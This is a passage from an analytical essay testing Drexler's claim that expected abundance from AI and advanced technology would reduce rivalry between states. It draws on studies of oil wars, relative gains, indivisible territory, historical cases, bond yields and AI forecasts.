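A resource's location affects how easily an army can take it. Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner tested this in their 2015 article *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars*, using the distances between oilfields and international borders. They studied conflicts between pairs of countries after the Second World War. Conflict was more likely when at least one of the two had oil, and more likely still when the oil was close to their shared border.

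If both countries had oil, conflict was more likely when one country's fields were much nearer to the border than the other's. This is because a war may move the border in either direction. A country with fields at the border could lose them by attacking, while one whose oil lies far inland could win its neighbour's fields and risk little of its own. Two countries with equally exposed oil have more reason to leave the border alone.

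This evidence bears more directly on rivalry between states than the studies of civil war do, but it concerns oil that is already known about, so it can't isolate the effect of expecting a windfall. It suggests that the total wealth of two neighbours is a poor guide to the danger of conflict between them, because a small oil field just across the border can be worth a short military campaign even when much larger reserves far from any border may not tempt anyone to attack.

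### Expecting to lose access

Oil discoveries promise gains to at least one side, but the expectation of loss may also lead to conflict. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in his 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War* that the amount of trade between two states is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether they will fight. A state that depends heavily on foreign goods has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but if it expects its suppliers to cut it off, its dependence gives it a reason to take what it needs by force while it still can.

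One of Copeland's cases is Japan in 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which froze Japanese assets that July and in effect stopped the sales. Japanese leaders could calculate how many months their reserves would last. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor and moved to seize South-East Asia, including the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Copeland argues that war looked better than peace to Japan because its expectations of future trade had collapsed.

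A critic can answer that Japan brought those expectations on itself. The United States froze Japan's assets just after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* traces the expansion to army officers who concluded from Germany's defeat in 1918 that a great power must be able to supply itself. If they wanted self-sufficiency before anyone threatened Japan's trade, the embargo affected the date and direction of the war more than its underlying cause.

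Copeland's theory can explain some of this, because officers who sought self-sufficiency evidently did not trust foreign suppliers. But if it is read this way, the theory becomes hard to test, since almost any aggressive state can be described as pessimistic about its future access. The embargo still shows that an expected loss can push an already expansionist state into war with a much stronger opponent.

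For expected abundance to discourage conflict, a government has to believe it will get a share. Two governments can both expect the world to become enormously richer and draw opposite conclusions about conflict if one of them expects its rivals to withhold the technology. That government would compare a poor future with a rich one it might reach by force, and the richer the second looked, the more it would stand to gain by fighting.

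### From oilfields to productivity

The oil studies concern expansions that are tiny by Drexler's standards. In Arezki and colleagues' data, the median giant discovery was worth about 9 percent of one year's GDP. Lei and Michaels found that discoveries might raise income per person by 4 to 6 percent, but the estimated effect disappeared when they added more controls. Drexler's example of growth too small to reconcile rivals is 50 percent, so we can't infer from these studies how people would behave if they expected a thousandfold gain.

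An oil windfall is also unusual in that the oil lies in one place, soldiers can capture it, and whoever controls the ground gets the income. A better way of designing medicines or running factories is not tied to one place. An invader could occupy a laboratory, but the knowledge would survive elsewhere, and the people who understood it might leave or refuse to work. These productivity gains would also raise wages if firms still needed workers, and in Lei and Michaels's model, higher wages give people more to lose by fighting. If machines replaced the workers, the income would go to the machines' owners or to the state, much as oil revenue does.

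Advanced technology still depends on chip factories, power stations and data centres that an army can reach, and a few countries have many more of them than others. These facilities are more fragile than an oilfield, which can start producing again after a war. A captured chip factory would be worth little without foreign suppliers of machines and materials, so a rival might gain more by destroying it than by occupying it. Neither the discovery studies nor the resource-war model was designed to measure such a motive to weaken the other side.

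Abundance may also make some of these goods more worth seizing, depending on the elasticity of demand. In the model, a thousandfold increase in a resource with an elasticity of 0.5 cuts the value of seizing all of it to a thousandth. With an elasticity of 2, the same increase makes it about 32 times as valuable, because buyers find so many new uses that their total spending rises. Food probably fits the first case. Computing may well fit the second, since spending on it has grown for decades while its price has fallen, although rising incomes explain part of that growth. If so, abundance would reduce the incentive to fight over farmland but increase it for the sites that supply computing power.

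## What do rivals still compete for when goods are plentiful?

Even if goods became a thousand times more plentiful, rivals could still want rank, power over one another and particular pieces of land, and a few might want to expand without limit. Cheap energy and computing would not settle who owns a holy city or which country leads an alliance. These wants weaken Drexler's argument to very different degrees.

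### Rank

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term positional goods in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. The value of such a good depends on how its holder ranks against other people, so growth cannot supply it to everyone. A degree helps its holder get a job partly because other applicants lack one. Hirsch compared the competition for these goods to a crowd where everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. He expected growth to make this competition worse, because people with enough material goods turn to positional ones.

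States compete for rank too. Only five have permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, and only one could be the first to land people on the Moon.

Drexler replies in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that everyone can have high living standards even if wealth is very unequal. The lower-ranked state need not be poor, since even a tenth of his thousandfold larger total is far more than either state has today. This doesn't show that the state would stop caring about its rank. There is evidence that income rank predicts well-being better than income itself, which suggests that many of its citizens would still care.

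The more a state values rank, the weaker the case for sharing. With logarithmic utility and a thousandfold expansion, a state without any concern for rank that would fall back to today's holding if it failed needs a 92 percent chance of success to justify trying for 90 percent of the total. If being ahead of its rival is also worth as much to it as doubling its wealth, and being behind is equally bad, the required chance falls to 86 percent. If being ahead is worth as much as the entire expansion, the required chance falls to 65 percent. It stays above 50 percent however much the state values rank.

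Countries can also lead in different things, such as science or football, and losing a contest for prestige seldom threatens a state's survival. Competition for rank therefore narrows Drexler's argument more than it refutes it. He makes an exception for the desire for power over other people, which he says "remains problematic" and treats as part of the security problem between unequal actors.

### Relative power

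In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars of international relations argued over whether states pursue absolute gains, meaning their own benefit, or relative gains, meaning a larger benefit than their rivals get. Liberal institutionalists thought states mostly cared about their own benefit and that international institutions could help them cooperate. Realists replied that no world government protects states from one another, so a state has to fear that a partner that gains more will later use its advantage against it. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988).

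Grieco wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds the gap. If k is 1, a state refuses any deal that gives its partner more than twice what it gets itself. If k is 0.5, it refuses when its partner would get more than three times as much. Growth that multiplies both payoffs by a thousand also multiplies U by a thousand, so the state refuses the same deals as before. Grieco expected k to be higher between old adversaries than between allies.

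Even a small k, the weight a state gives to its lead over a rival, can undo the effect of abundance and return states to a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt version of Drexler's game, a state facing a cooperative rival gains only 5 points more by cooperating than by dominating, but dominating puts it 195 points ahead. Domination therefore becomes the better choice once k exceeds about 0.026.

That result depends on there being only two states. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two actors but matter much less when there are more. Suppose a deal brings a state 1 unit and its partner 2. If they are the only two states, the first falls behind by 1. If there are ten states and it compares itself with the average of the other nine, that average rises by only 0.22, so the state moves ahead by 0.78.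 If it refused the deal, it would gain nothing on the eight states outside it.

This average would do little to reassure a state that fears its partner much more than the other eight. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal answered with a further proof that his main result did not depend on them. He had already accepted that relative gains could affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. That could apply to Drexler's game, which has only two great powers.

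Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked why states would care about relative gains. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that states simply preferred either absolute or relative gains. Powell traced the concern to the constraints states face, so the same state might ignore a partner's larger gain in one situation and fear it in another. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), Powell argued in a later article that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause, since a state's interest in relative gains depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If so, k, the weight a state gives to relative gains, is not fixed and should be small where a richer neighbour cannot easily conquer a poorer one.

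In Powell's model of bargaining over territory, a state prefers war to the status quo when p(1 − d) > q, where p is its chance of winning, d is the fraction that war destroys, and q is the share it already holds. The condition does not depend on how much the total grows. Suppose a deal would make states A and B each a thousand times richer, from 0.5 to 500, but would also give B a 90 percent chance of conquering A in a war that destroyed a tenth of the total. For B, p(1 − d) is 0.81 and q is 0.5, so B would rather fight than keep its 500.

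B could use this threat to demand 81 percent of the total. A would keep the other 19 percent, or 190, which is still 380 times what it has now. A should accept the deal if it could rely on B to stop there, but B might demand more later or conquer A.

Suppose that under the deal A would keep its 500 unless it were conquered, which would leave it with 1 percent of what it holds today. With logarithmic utility, A should take the deal unless it puts the chance of conquest above 60 percent. If the deal offered only 50 percent growth, A should refuse at any risk above 8 percent. Expected abundance therefore gives a state good reason to tolerate a partner's growing power, as Drexler would hope. But many governments would consider losing their independence worse than any poverty. A government that thought conquest ten times as bad as the expansion was good would refuse at any risk above 9 percent.

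A may not be able to refuse. If B can develop the technology alone, refusing leaves A poor as well as vulnerable, and A then has the same reasons as a declining state to arm or strike early. Relative power can therefore defeat the argument where new wealth brings the means of conquest, but it is a much smaller obstacle where defence is secure.

States can also use military power to get better terms in disputes without conquering anyone. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states whose arms influence how they settle a set of disputed issues, as well as deterring attack or taking territory. The states can save money by limiting their military competition, but only up to the point where one of them would prefer to attack. The cost of arming to deter a rival makes the status quo less attractive to a state, which makes that state harder to deter in turn.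 This feedback can keep both sides heavily armed even if each knows the other's aims. Two very rich states could therefore keep competing for their preferred rules on trade or borders.

### Land, faith and sovereignty

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that states can always divide anything important enough to fight over, but that every division is zero-sum. Its example is the 1993 agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed after the war of 1962. Any goodwill that followed was an added benefit, but India still had less land than it wanted. If abundance arrives as expected, the added benefit would be very large, but the two sides would still have to decide where the border runs.

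Other scholars doubt that every stake can be divided. Powell cites Ron Hassner, who argues that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that they come to see other disputed land the same way the longer a dispute lasts. Powell also cites Stacie Goddard, who thinks that whether a stake seems divisible depends on how the parties justify their claims while they bargain. A government that has told its citizens for thirty years that an island is an inseparable part of the nation will find it hard to accept half of it.

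Powell's answer is that rivals could draw lots. Suppose states A and B dispute a city worth 100 to whichever holds it. A would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the city's value. Fighting is worth 48 to A and 32 to B. A lottery with the same odds is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, because nothing is destroyed. But the loser of the draw still has its army and may refuse to hand over the city, so the commitment problem remains.

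A side payment might persuade one state to give up its claim, and it seems natural to expect richer states to find this easier. Whether they do depends on how quickly wealth loses its value. Suppose that A holds 0.5 today and would give up its claim to a holy site for 0.1, a fifth of its holding. Suppose also that its attachment to the site stays equally strong as it gets richer. These are the payments it would require, where *a* again measures how quickly extra resources lose value:

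| How A values wealth | Payment required today | Payment required when A holds 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (a = 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Logarithmic (a = 1) | 0.1 | 100 |
| Steeper than logarithmic (a = 1.5) | 0.1 | No amount is enough |

With linear utility, the payment A would need to give up the site becomes a trivial share of its wealth as it grows richer. With logarithmic utility, the payment remains a fifth of A's wealth, so the deal is no easier than before. With a = 1.5, extra wealth loses value faster, and once A is about 130 times richer than today, no payment is enough because nothing more it could buy would matter to it as much as the site. This is a problem for Drexler's argument, because the rapid fall in the value of extra wealth that makes a rich state content with half of the total also makes it impossible to pay it to give up the site.

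The same state would still be reluctant to fight for the site. If it held 500 and losing a war would reduce that to 0.5, it would need a 92 percent chance of winning to make war worthwhile. So abundance might leave many disputes over sacred land unresolved but peaceful, as long as war would endanger the wealth.

Settling disputes over sacred or symbolic land would probably take concessions of a similar kind, such as access for pilgrims, joint administration, or recognition of a claim elsewhere. Wealth can still weaken the practical reasons for wanting land. A state that can desalinate water cheaply has less need of its neighbour's river, and one with good defences has less need of a buffer zone. Money is least able to settle the symbolic dispute that remains, but that dispute may no longer be enough to start a war.

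### Aims without an upper limit

An actor that values each additional unit of resources as much as the last never has enough, and its willingness to gamble hardly falls as it gets richer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a reason to expect more such actors in a rich world. People who become enormously wealthy satisfy their ordinary wants and may then turn to the preferences for which extra resources lose value most slowly.

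As wealth grows, an ambition that hardly matters today can come to dominate an actor's choices. Suppose an actor's utility from ordinary wants is the logarithm of its holdings, and its wish to spread a faith adds 0.01 for every unit it holds. It can accept half of the total or try to seize 90 percent, and failure would leave it with 10 percent. If the total grows from 1 unit to 1.5, the actor needs a 73 percent chance of success to justify the attempt, about the same as it would need without the religious ambition. If the total grows to 1,000 units, it needs only a 55 percent chance. Greater wealth makes this actor more willing to take the risk, which is the opposite of what Drexler expects.

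Actors with different values can sometimes reach a compromise that suits both very well. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society where most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life and a smaller group wants to create as much well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get almost everything they wanted. Two groups may also be able to use the same resources to pursue different goals. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members have both.

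Such bargains are much harder when both sides value each extra unit of resources as much as the last and do not mind waiting for it. If each side has its own very specific idea of the best use of a galaxy, MacAskill and Moorhouse think a compromise is unlikely to give either much more than it would get by keeping its own share. Similar values can make bargaining even harder. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

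Goldstein and Salib reply in *Liberalism Forever* that this argument treats the total as fixed. If one civilisation specialised in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, both could get more of what they want by trading. Trade would be valuable even if the two civilisations had already claimed the whole universe, because every year of delay puts more galaxies permanently out of reach. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that scarcity will end, since a growing population could keep average consumption from rising very far. They are right about trade, but it mainly gives each side a reason not to destroy a useful partner. Both sides would still care about their share of the larger total.

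Rivals with nothing to trade do not necessarily have a reason to fight. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that agents with different values may do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything. Rivals with unlimited aims will never be satisfied with what they have, but the losses they would suffer in a war can still restrain them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people whose ordinary wants are still unmet might settle now for a share that satisfies them, but would want as much as possible once they were rich. This supports reaching agreement before abundance arrives, which Drexler also favours, for a different reason. Bargaining also gives each side an incentive to make threats. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who cares about them. On many moral views, carrying out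 even a few such threats could cancel much of the good that compromise achieves.

Compromise is hardest with an actor that wants expansion for its own sake. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two ways that competition can go wrong. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to coordinate. But some values may give their holders a lasting advantage that coordination cannot remove. His extreme case is a "locust-like" value system, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Rivals who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would not, and they could offer the locusts nothing in return for slowing down.

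Carlsmith's worry applies even if there are few locusts at the start. If a faction has 1 percent of all resources and grows by 5 percent a year while everyone else grows by 4 percent, it takes about 480 years to match the rest. At growth rates of 50 and 40 percent, it takes about 67 years. A small difference in values therefore stays harmless for much less time when expansion is rapid. More ordinary differences could have a similar effect, since actors who are willing to lie, or who do not stop to reflect, may also grow faster than more scrupulous ones.

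The others' losses would depend on whether they could defend what they held. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 percent, and so estimated that the future would lose about a fifth of its value if locusts were left unchecked. Carlsmith is wary of anyone who is confident about space warfare. He thinks the best futures would probably require considerable control over such competition, perhaps including a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. That control frightens him because it could also produce tyranny or stagnation. Whoever enforced the ban would need lasting superiority over anyone tempted to break it, and rivals would have strong reason to compete for that position.

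## Under what conditions do actors foresee abundance and act on it?

Drexler's argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* depends on governments foreseeing abundance, because they cannot respond to it otherwise. This foresight consists of several beliefs, and a government can hold some without the others.

| What a government has to believe | What it is likely to do otherwise |
|---|---|
| The technology is feasible | Compete for today's resources as if the total could not grow |
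| It will arrive within the period the government plans for | Accept that it is coming and leave it to a successor |
| It changes the government's own interests | Treat the technology as a new weapon in the old rivalry |
| Its rivals have reached the same conclusions | Arm against a grab that it would not attempt itself |
| It will receive a share | Try to take the technology, or stop others from having it |

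Leaders can have much shorter planning horizons than would serve their country. A leader with a 15 percent chance of losing office each year has about a 20 percent chance of staying in office for ten years and a 4 percent chance of staying for twenty. If such a leader cares only about what happens while in office, abundance twenty years away will have almost no effect on their decisions, even if it is certain to arrive.

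To act on expected abundance, a state has to be very confident about what its rival believes. In the stag hunt version of Drexler's game, it has to be about 95 percent sure that its rival sees things the same way.

A state that expects to get richer may still try to seize more if it expects only a small share of the new total. Suppose again that a state holds half of today's total, that the total grows a thousandfold, and that the state values resources logarithmically. A successful grab would give it 90 percent of the new total, and a failed one would leave it with what it has now. If it expects half of the new total without fighting, it needs a 92 percent chance of success to justify a grab. If it expects a tenth, it needs 71 percent, and if it expects a hundredth, 40 percent. If it expects a thousandth, it needs only 9 percent, even though that share would be double what it holds now.

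### When only one side foresees it

The model of a declining state shows what can happen when rivals disagree about the future. State A has an even chance of winning a war today but will have to settle for 40 percent of tomorrow's total if it waits. Fighting costs each side 0.2 and destroys nothing else. Suppose that one state, both or neither expects sixfold growth, and that anyone who doesn't expect it expects no growth at all. These are the shares of today's total that A would demand as the price of peace, and that B would give:

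| Who expects sixfold growth | Least A would accept | Most B would give | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39 percent | 79 percent | Yes |
| Only B, the rising state | 39 percent | 100 percent | Yes |
| Both | 84 percent | 100 percent | Yes |
| Only A, the declining state | 84 percent | 79 percent | No |

B expects the total to stay the same, so it would not give up everything it has today to protect its 60 percent share, as it would if it expected sixfold growth. It may also think that A is bluffing, because B calculates that A should settle for 39 percent. Sharing the forecast keeps the peace only for some levels of expected growth, since no deal would be possible if both expected growth of more than 7.8-fold.

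The result reverses if war would destroy enough of the growth. If war would destroy 30 percent of tomorrow's total, for example, expecting sixfold growth lowers A's minimum demand from 26 percent to 3 percent, whatever B believes.

Different expectations can also make peaceful trade easier. A government that expects energy to become cheap should be willing to give up an oilfield, and a rival that doesn't expect this will be glad to have it. The first government might ask for mineral rights or a stake in a chip factory in return. The bargain may not last, because the rival will eventually realize that it gave up the more valuable asset.

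### Realistic and credible technologies

Drexler attributes the lack of foresight to governments judging technologies by whether respectable people discuss them. He calls a technology realistic if physics and engineering show that it is possible, and credible if policymakers can take it seriously without embarrassment. Credibility varies between communities and over time.

In the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he matched several realistic technologies with milder ones that people could already discuss:

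| Realistic, in Drexler's view | Plausible enough to discuss |
|---|---|
| AI services at a superintelligent level | Extensive use of high-end AI |
| Production that only the laws of physics limit | Strong automation that factories can scale up |
| Energy on the scale of the solar system, 10²⁶ watts | Very cheap solar power |
| Materials from across the solar system | Asteroid mining and more efficient use of resources |
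| Absolute defensive stability | Greater defensive stability |

The energy figure is about five trillion times what humanity uses now, which helps explain why officials would rather talk about solar panels. Drexler suggests that the milder technologies raise the same kinds of opportunity and risk, so policies designed for them would also suit the extreme ones, but this is only partly true. Under logarithmic utility, tenfold growth changes the odds of a grab by most of the amount that thousandfold growth would, but very cheap solar power would not on its own bring close to tenfold growth. An analyst who considered only the milder cases might therefore reasonably conclude that competition over shares would continue much as before.

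Whether actors foresee abundance also depends on who decides what is realistic. In a footnote to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says that a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the physical principles behind his proposals for atomically precise manufacturing and called for research, but that its 2006 report was then buried for political reasons. The committee was more guarded than this suggests. It wrote that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory. Even when a machine is known to be possible, it is hard to predict when anyone will build it. In the 1990s Drexler expected working assemblers by now, and nobody has made one.

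Since 2018 the AI on his list has become much more credible than the physical technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sees a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, and expects a century of technological progress to follow in less than ten years. *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in July 2026, examines a claim by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that a population of superhuman AIs would probably have molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI splits the claim into two steps. It considers the first, in which automated research quickly makes AI far more capable, "quite plausible". The second, from very capable AI to radical physical technology, has received less attention.

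This uneven progress could be worse for peace than general disbelief. A government that believes in powerful AI but not in the material abundance it might bring has good reason to treat AI as a decisive weapon and little reason to expect wealth worth sharing.

### Making plans before anyone is convinced

Drexler recommends preparing plans while official policy stays competitive, much as armed forces keep plans for wars they don't expect. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* proposes three kinds of preparation. Engineers and institutional experts would study how quickly states could deploy defences and inspection systems. Political analysts would ask how each country's view of its interests might change. Unofficial contacts would help people who influence strategy in rival capitals understand the options.

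He also sketches how the plans might come into use. In his scenario, studies of AI-enabled defence draw on lessons from US–Soviet arms control and lead to unofficial talks. When growing uncertainty forces governments to reconsider their strategies, security establishments accept a new approach partly because they get to develop the defensive systems.

The plans would have to appeal to people with very different interests. In the talk, Drexler names the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. He suggests that abundance could end poverty without changing who is richer than whom. In his extravagant example, billionaires build starships while the poorest people have "only" orbital spacecraft, so both can expect a share. Powerful groups are more likely to support a transition if they expect to keep their position.

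The plan depends on events convincing governments long enough before one of them can win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, if present trends continue until AI systems do as much research as humans, AI research effort will then be growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. At that rate, AI would go from 1 percent of the human research effort to matching it in about 17 months. Officials who dismissed AI research at 1 percent would have little more than a budget cycle to reconsider. The same paper imagines the Cuban Missile Crisis happening ten times faster, in 31 hours. It quotes Robert Kennedy's judgement that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

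Drexler answers that work done for a slow transition would also serve for a fast one. This is probably right for technical studies but less convincing for trust between rivals. Rivals learn nothing from a contingency plan that stays in a ministry's files, so trust would depend heavily on the unofficial talks. AI Prospects, the introduction to Drexler's series of articles, warns that without shared understanding states may pursue obsolete goals, because they still assume that economic competition is win-or-lose and that offensive weapons bring an advantage.

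### Hitler on bread and land

In *Zweites Buch* (the "Second Book", which he wrote in 1928 and never published), Hitler considered higher crop yields as an alternative to conquest and rejected them. He argued that a nation whose population outgrows its fixed territory can take land, let hunger or birth control limit its numbers, send emigrants abroad, get more from its soil, or sell manufactured goods to buy food. He saw only conquest as a lasting solution.

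Hitler accepted that steam ploughs and artificial fertilisers had raised yields enormously, but he was sure there was a limit to how far yields could rise. He did not think Germany could rely on trade instead, because more and more industrial countries were competing for markets that he expected to shrink. He also argued that people judge their standard of living by what they see abroad, and that Germans compared themselves with Americans, who had far more land per person and could also increase their output. By that reasoning, no improvement in German farming could be enough, because part of what he wanted was for Germany to rank higher relative to other countries.

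Hitler wrote that schemes to settle and improve land inside Germany often harmed foreign policy. They led ordinary citizens to believe they could make a living at home through hard work, when in his view the nation should have been concentrating its strength on winning territory. He evidently thought that people who expected plenty would be less willing to fight for land. Drexler makes the same connection, but Hitler saw it as a danger.

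The historian Timothy Snyder argues in *Black Earth* (2015), in a passage quoted in First Things' *The Green and the Brown*, that Hitler saw agricultural science as a threat to his whole system, because growing more food on the same land would remove the case for taking more land. Hitler therefore denied what plant breeding, fertilisers and irrigation were beginning to achieve. According to Prospect's *The Auschwitz Paradox*, Snyder connects this with Hitler's antisemitism, since Hitler blamed Jews for encouraging the belief that science would one day make German soil fertile enough. The historian Richard Overy likewise says that Snyder's Hitler drew his outlook from the idea of ecological disaster.

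In her First Things review, Helen Andrews says she thinks Snyder quotes too selectively. Hitler praised the progress of farming and said only that it had limits, a reasonable view when German yields per hectare were already 50 percent above the world average. In 1930 the Nazi party published a statement, signed by Hitler, that promised subsidies for fertiliser and soil testing and called a considerable increase in productivity "perfectly possible". His government later spent more on agronomy than on any other biological science. Mosaic's *Timothy Snyder, the Newton of the Holocaust* (2015) objects more broadly that Snyder explains Hitler through grain hybridization and food storage instead of through his ideology.

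Andrews is right that Hitler did not despise the science. But he also wrote flatly in his 1928 manuscript that it is false to expect a considerable increase in the productivity of the soil. Two years later, when his party wanted farmers' votes, it told them the opposite. Snyder has more support on the manuscript's claim about soil than Andrews allows.

Hitler badly underestimated how many people Germany could support. He called 136 people per square kilometre an unhealthy density, but by the 1980s West Germany had about 250 and a far higher standard of living, thanks to much better crop yields and the foreign trade he distrusted. A correct forecast probably would not have restrained him, though, because he believed that struggle between nations drove human development and that abolishing it would be catastrophic. Disbelief in the technology gives such a leader a convenient excuse for war,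 and proof that it works removes the excuse but does less to change his motive.

### Electricity too cheap to meter

Officials predicted that atomic power would bring abundance, but it did not. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected much longer lives and an end to regional famines. Many engineers were more cautious, and some historians think Strauss had nuclear fusion in mind.

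Both superpowers could see the prospect of abundant nuclear power. In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers pool material for peaceful use, and his proposal led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor at Obninsk to its grid in June 1954. Yet the American nuclear stockpile grew from about 2,000 warheads in 1954 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

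This is weak evidence against Drexler, because cheap electricity is not what he meant by abundance. Rich countries spend around 2 percent of national income on electricity, so making it free would save them about that much directly, and any further gain would have to come from new uses. Nuclear electricity did not turn out to be free either, because reactors are expensive to build even though uranium is cheap. Nuclear plants now supply about 9 percent of the world's electricity.

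The nuclear case is troubling because it suggests that when a technology brings both wealth and weapons, governments may plan around the weapons. American and Soviet leaders could promise cheap power in speeches and still plan their forces around the bomb, which already existed. Peaceful nuclear programmes also spread the means of making weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

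### What bond prices suggest

Speeches and manuscripts show what particular people said. Bond prices reflect what investors are prepared to bet on, and a belief in coming abundance ought to affect them, because someone who expects to be much richer has less reason to save. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish first made this argument in January 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, r:

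r = ρ + a × g

Here ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and a measures how quickly extra resources lose value, as before. If ρ is 1 percent and a is 1.26, expected growth of 2 percent a year gives a real rate of about 3.5 percent, and expected growth of 20 percent gives about 26 percent. People who expect such fast growth have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect AI to kill everyone, so either belief should push rates up.

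To check that the formula describes real markets, the three economists compared real interest rates with growth expectations across countries, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation. Rates were higher where people expected faster growth. Long-term real rates were low when the economists first wrote, so they concluded that investors did not expect either outcome soon.

That evidence is strong against the view that investors are nearly certain of such a change, but much weaker against the view that they think it moderately likely. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that in thirty years they will be either dead or a thousand times richer. In either case, the payout from a thirty-year bond would be worth almost nothing to them, so the bond's price falls by about 10 percent. That raises its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points. Even a 50 percent chance adds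 just 2.3 points.

Ordinary economic news can easily hide changes of that size. The real yield on thirty-year inflation-linked US bonds rose from roughly 1.5 percent in early 2023 to roughly 2.5 percent in 2025. Taken alone, that one-point rise would correspond to a 26 percent chance of abundance or extinction, but heavy government borrowing and the end of the Federal Reserve's large bond purchases could explain all of it.

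In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to avoid this problem by measuring how US yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect abundance sooner, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, yields on ordinary government, inflation-linked and corporate bonds fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were economically large, and largest at long maturities. In a simple model of investors' choices, they mean that investors either lowered their growth expectations or thought that extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

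Prices react only to how a release differs from what investors expected, so yields could fall even if investors believed strongly in AI but found a new model slightly disappointing. There were few major releases in those two years, and other news may have moved yields in the same weeks. Investors may also have believed in the technology but doubted that they would share in the gains. Someone who thinks AI will enrich its owners and eliminate ordinary jobs has reason to save more, which would push yields down.

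### Competing for a share in advance

Caleb Maresca's model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) centres on how future wealth is divided. In the model, AI eventually takes over work that people do for wages, and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of that control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households try to get richer beforehand.

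Suppose two households have 100 each, and AI will produce an income of 1,000 that they will divide in proportion to their wealth. If one household saves another 10, its share rises from 500 to about 524. If both save another 10, their efforts cancel out, as in the Tullock contest, and each still gets 500 despite consuming less.

Maresca's model uses published forecasts to set the likely date of transformative AI. When households divide control in proportion to wealth, the one-year interest rate before the technology arrives rises to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without competition for control. The return on productive capital is lower than the interest rate because people accept less income from capital that also gives them a share of future control.

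Real interest rates have been nowhere near those levels, so either few savers expect transformative AI soon or savers don't expect wealth to determine who controls it. The model's results are calculated from assumptions, without data on how households behave. The model matters for Drexler's argument because everyone in it foresees abundance, knows that the others do too, and expects a share. They compete anyway, because the size of their share depends on what they do now. Governments that expected their future wealth to depend on their current computing power would have the same reason to race for chips.

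### How far forecasters disagree

Anyone who wanted to act on AI forecasts in 2026 had to choose among very different dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert on the panel gave artificial general intelligence an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. "Superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on other questions, gave 2047. In July, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, was October 2032 for the site's "first general AI system".

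Some of this gap comes from definitions. The institute's definition is demanding, since it requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But a government with a ten-year plan would include the technology if it used the earlier date and leave it out if it used the later one. Its rival might use the other date, and then only one side would foresee the technology, which is what caused the bargaining failure between A and B.

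None of these dates is a forecast of abundance. Epoch AI splits the argument into two steps, which implies that general AI might exist for years before factories and power stations multiply. If so, rivals could agree on when general AI will arrive and still disagree about whether it will make them rich.

### Zero-sum thinking

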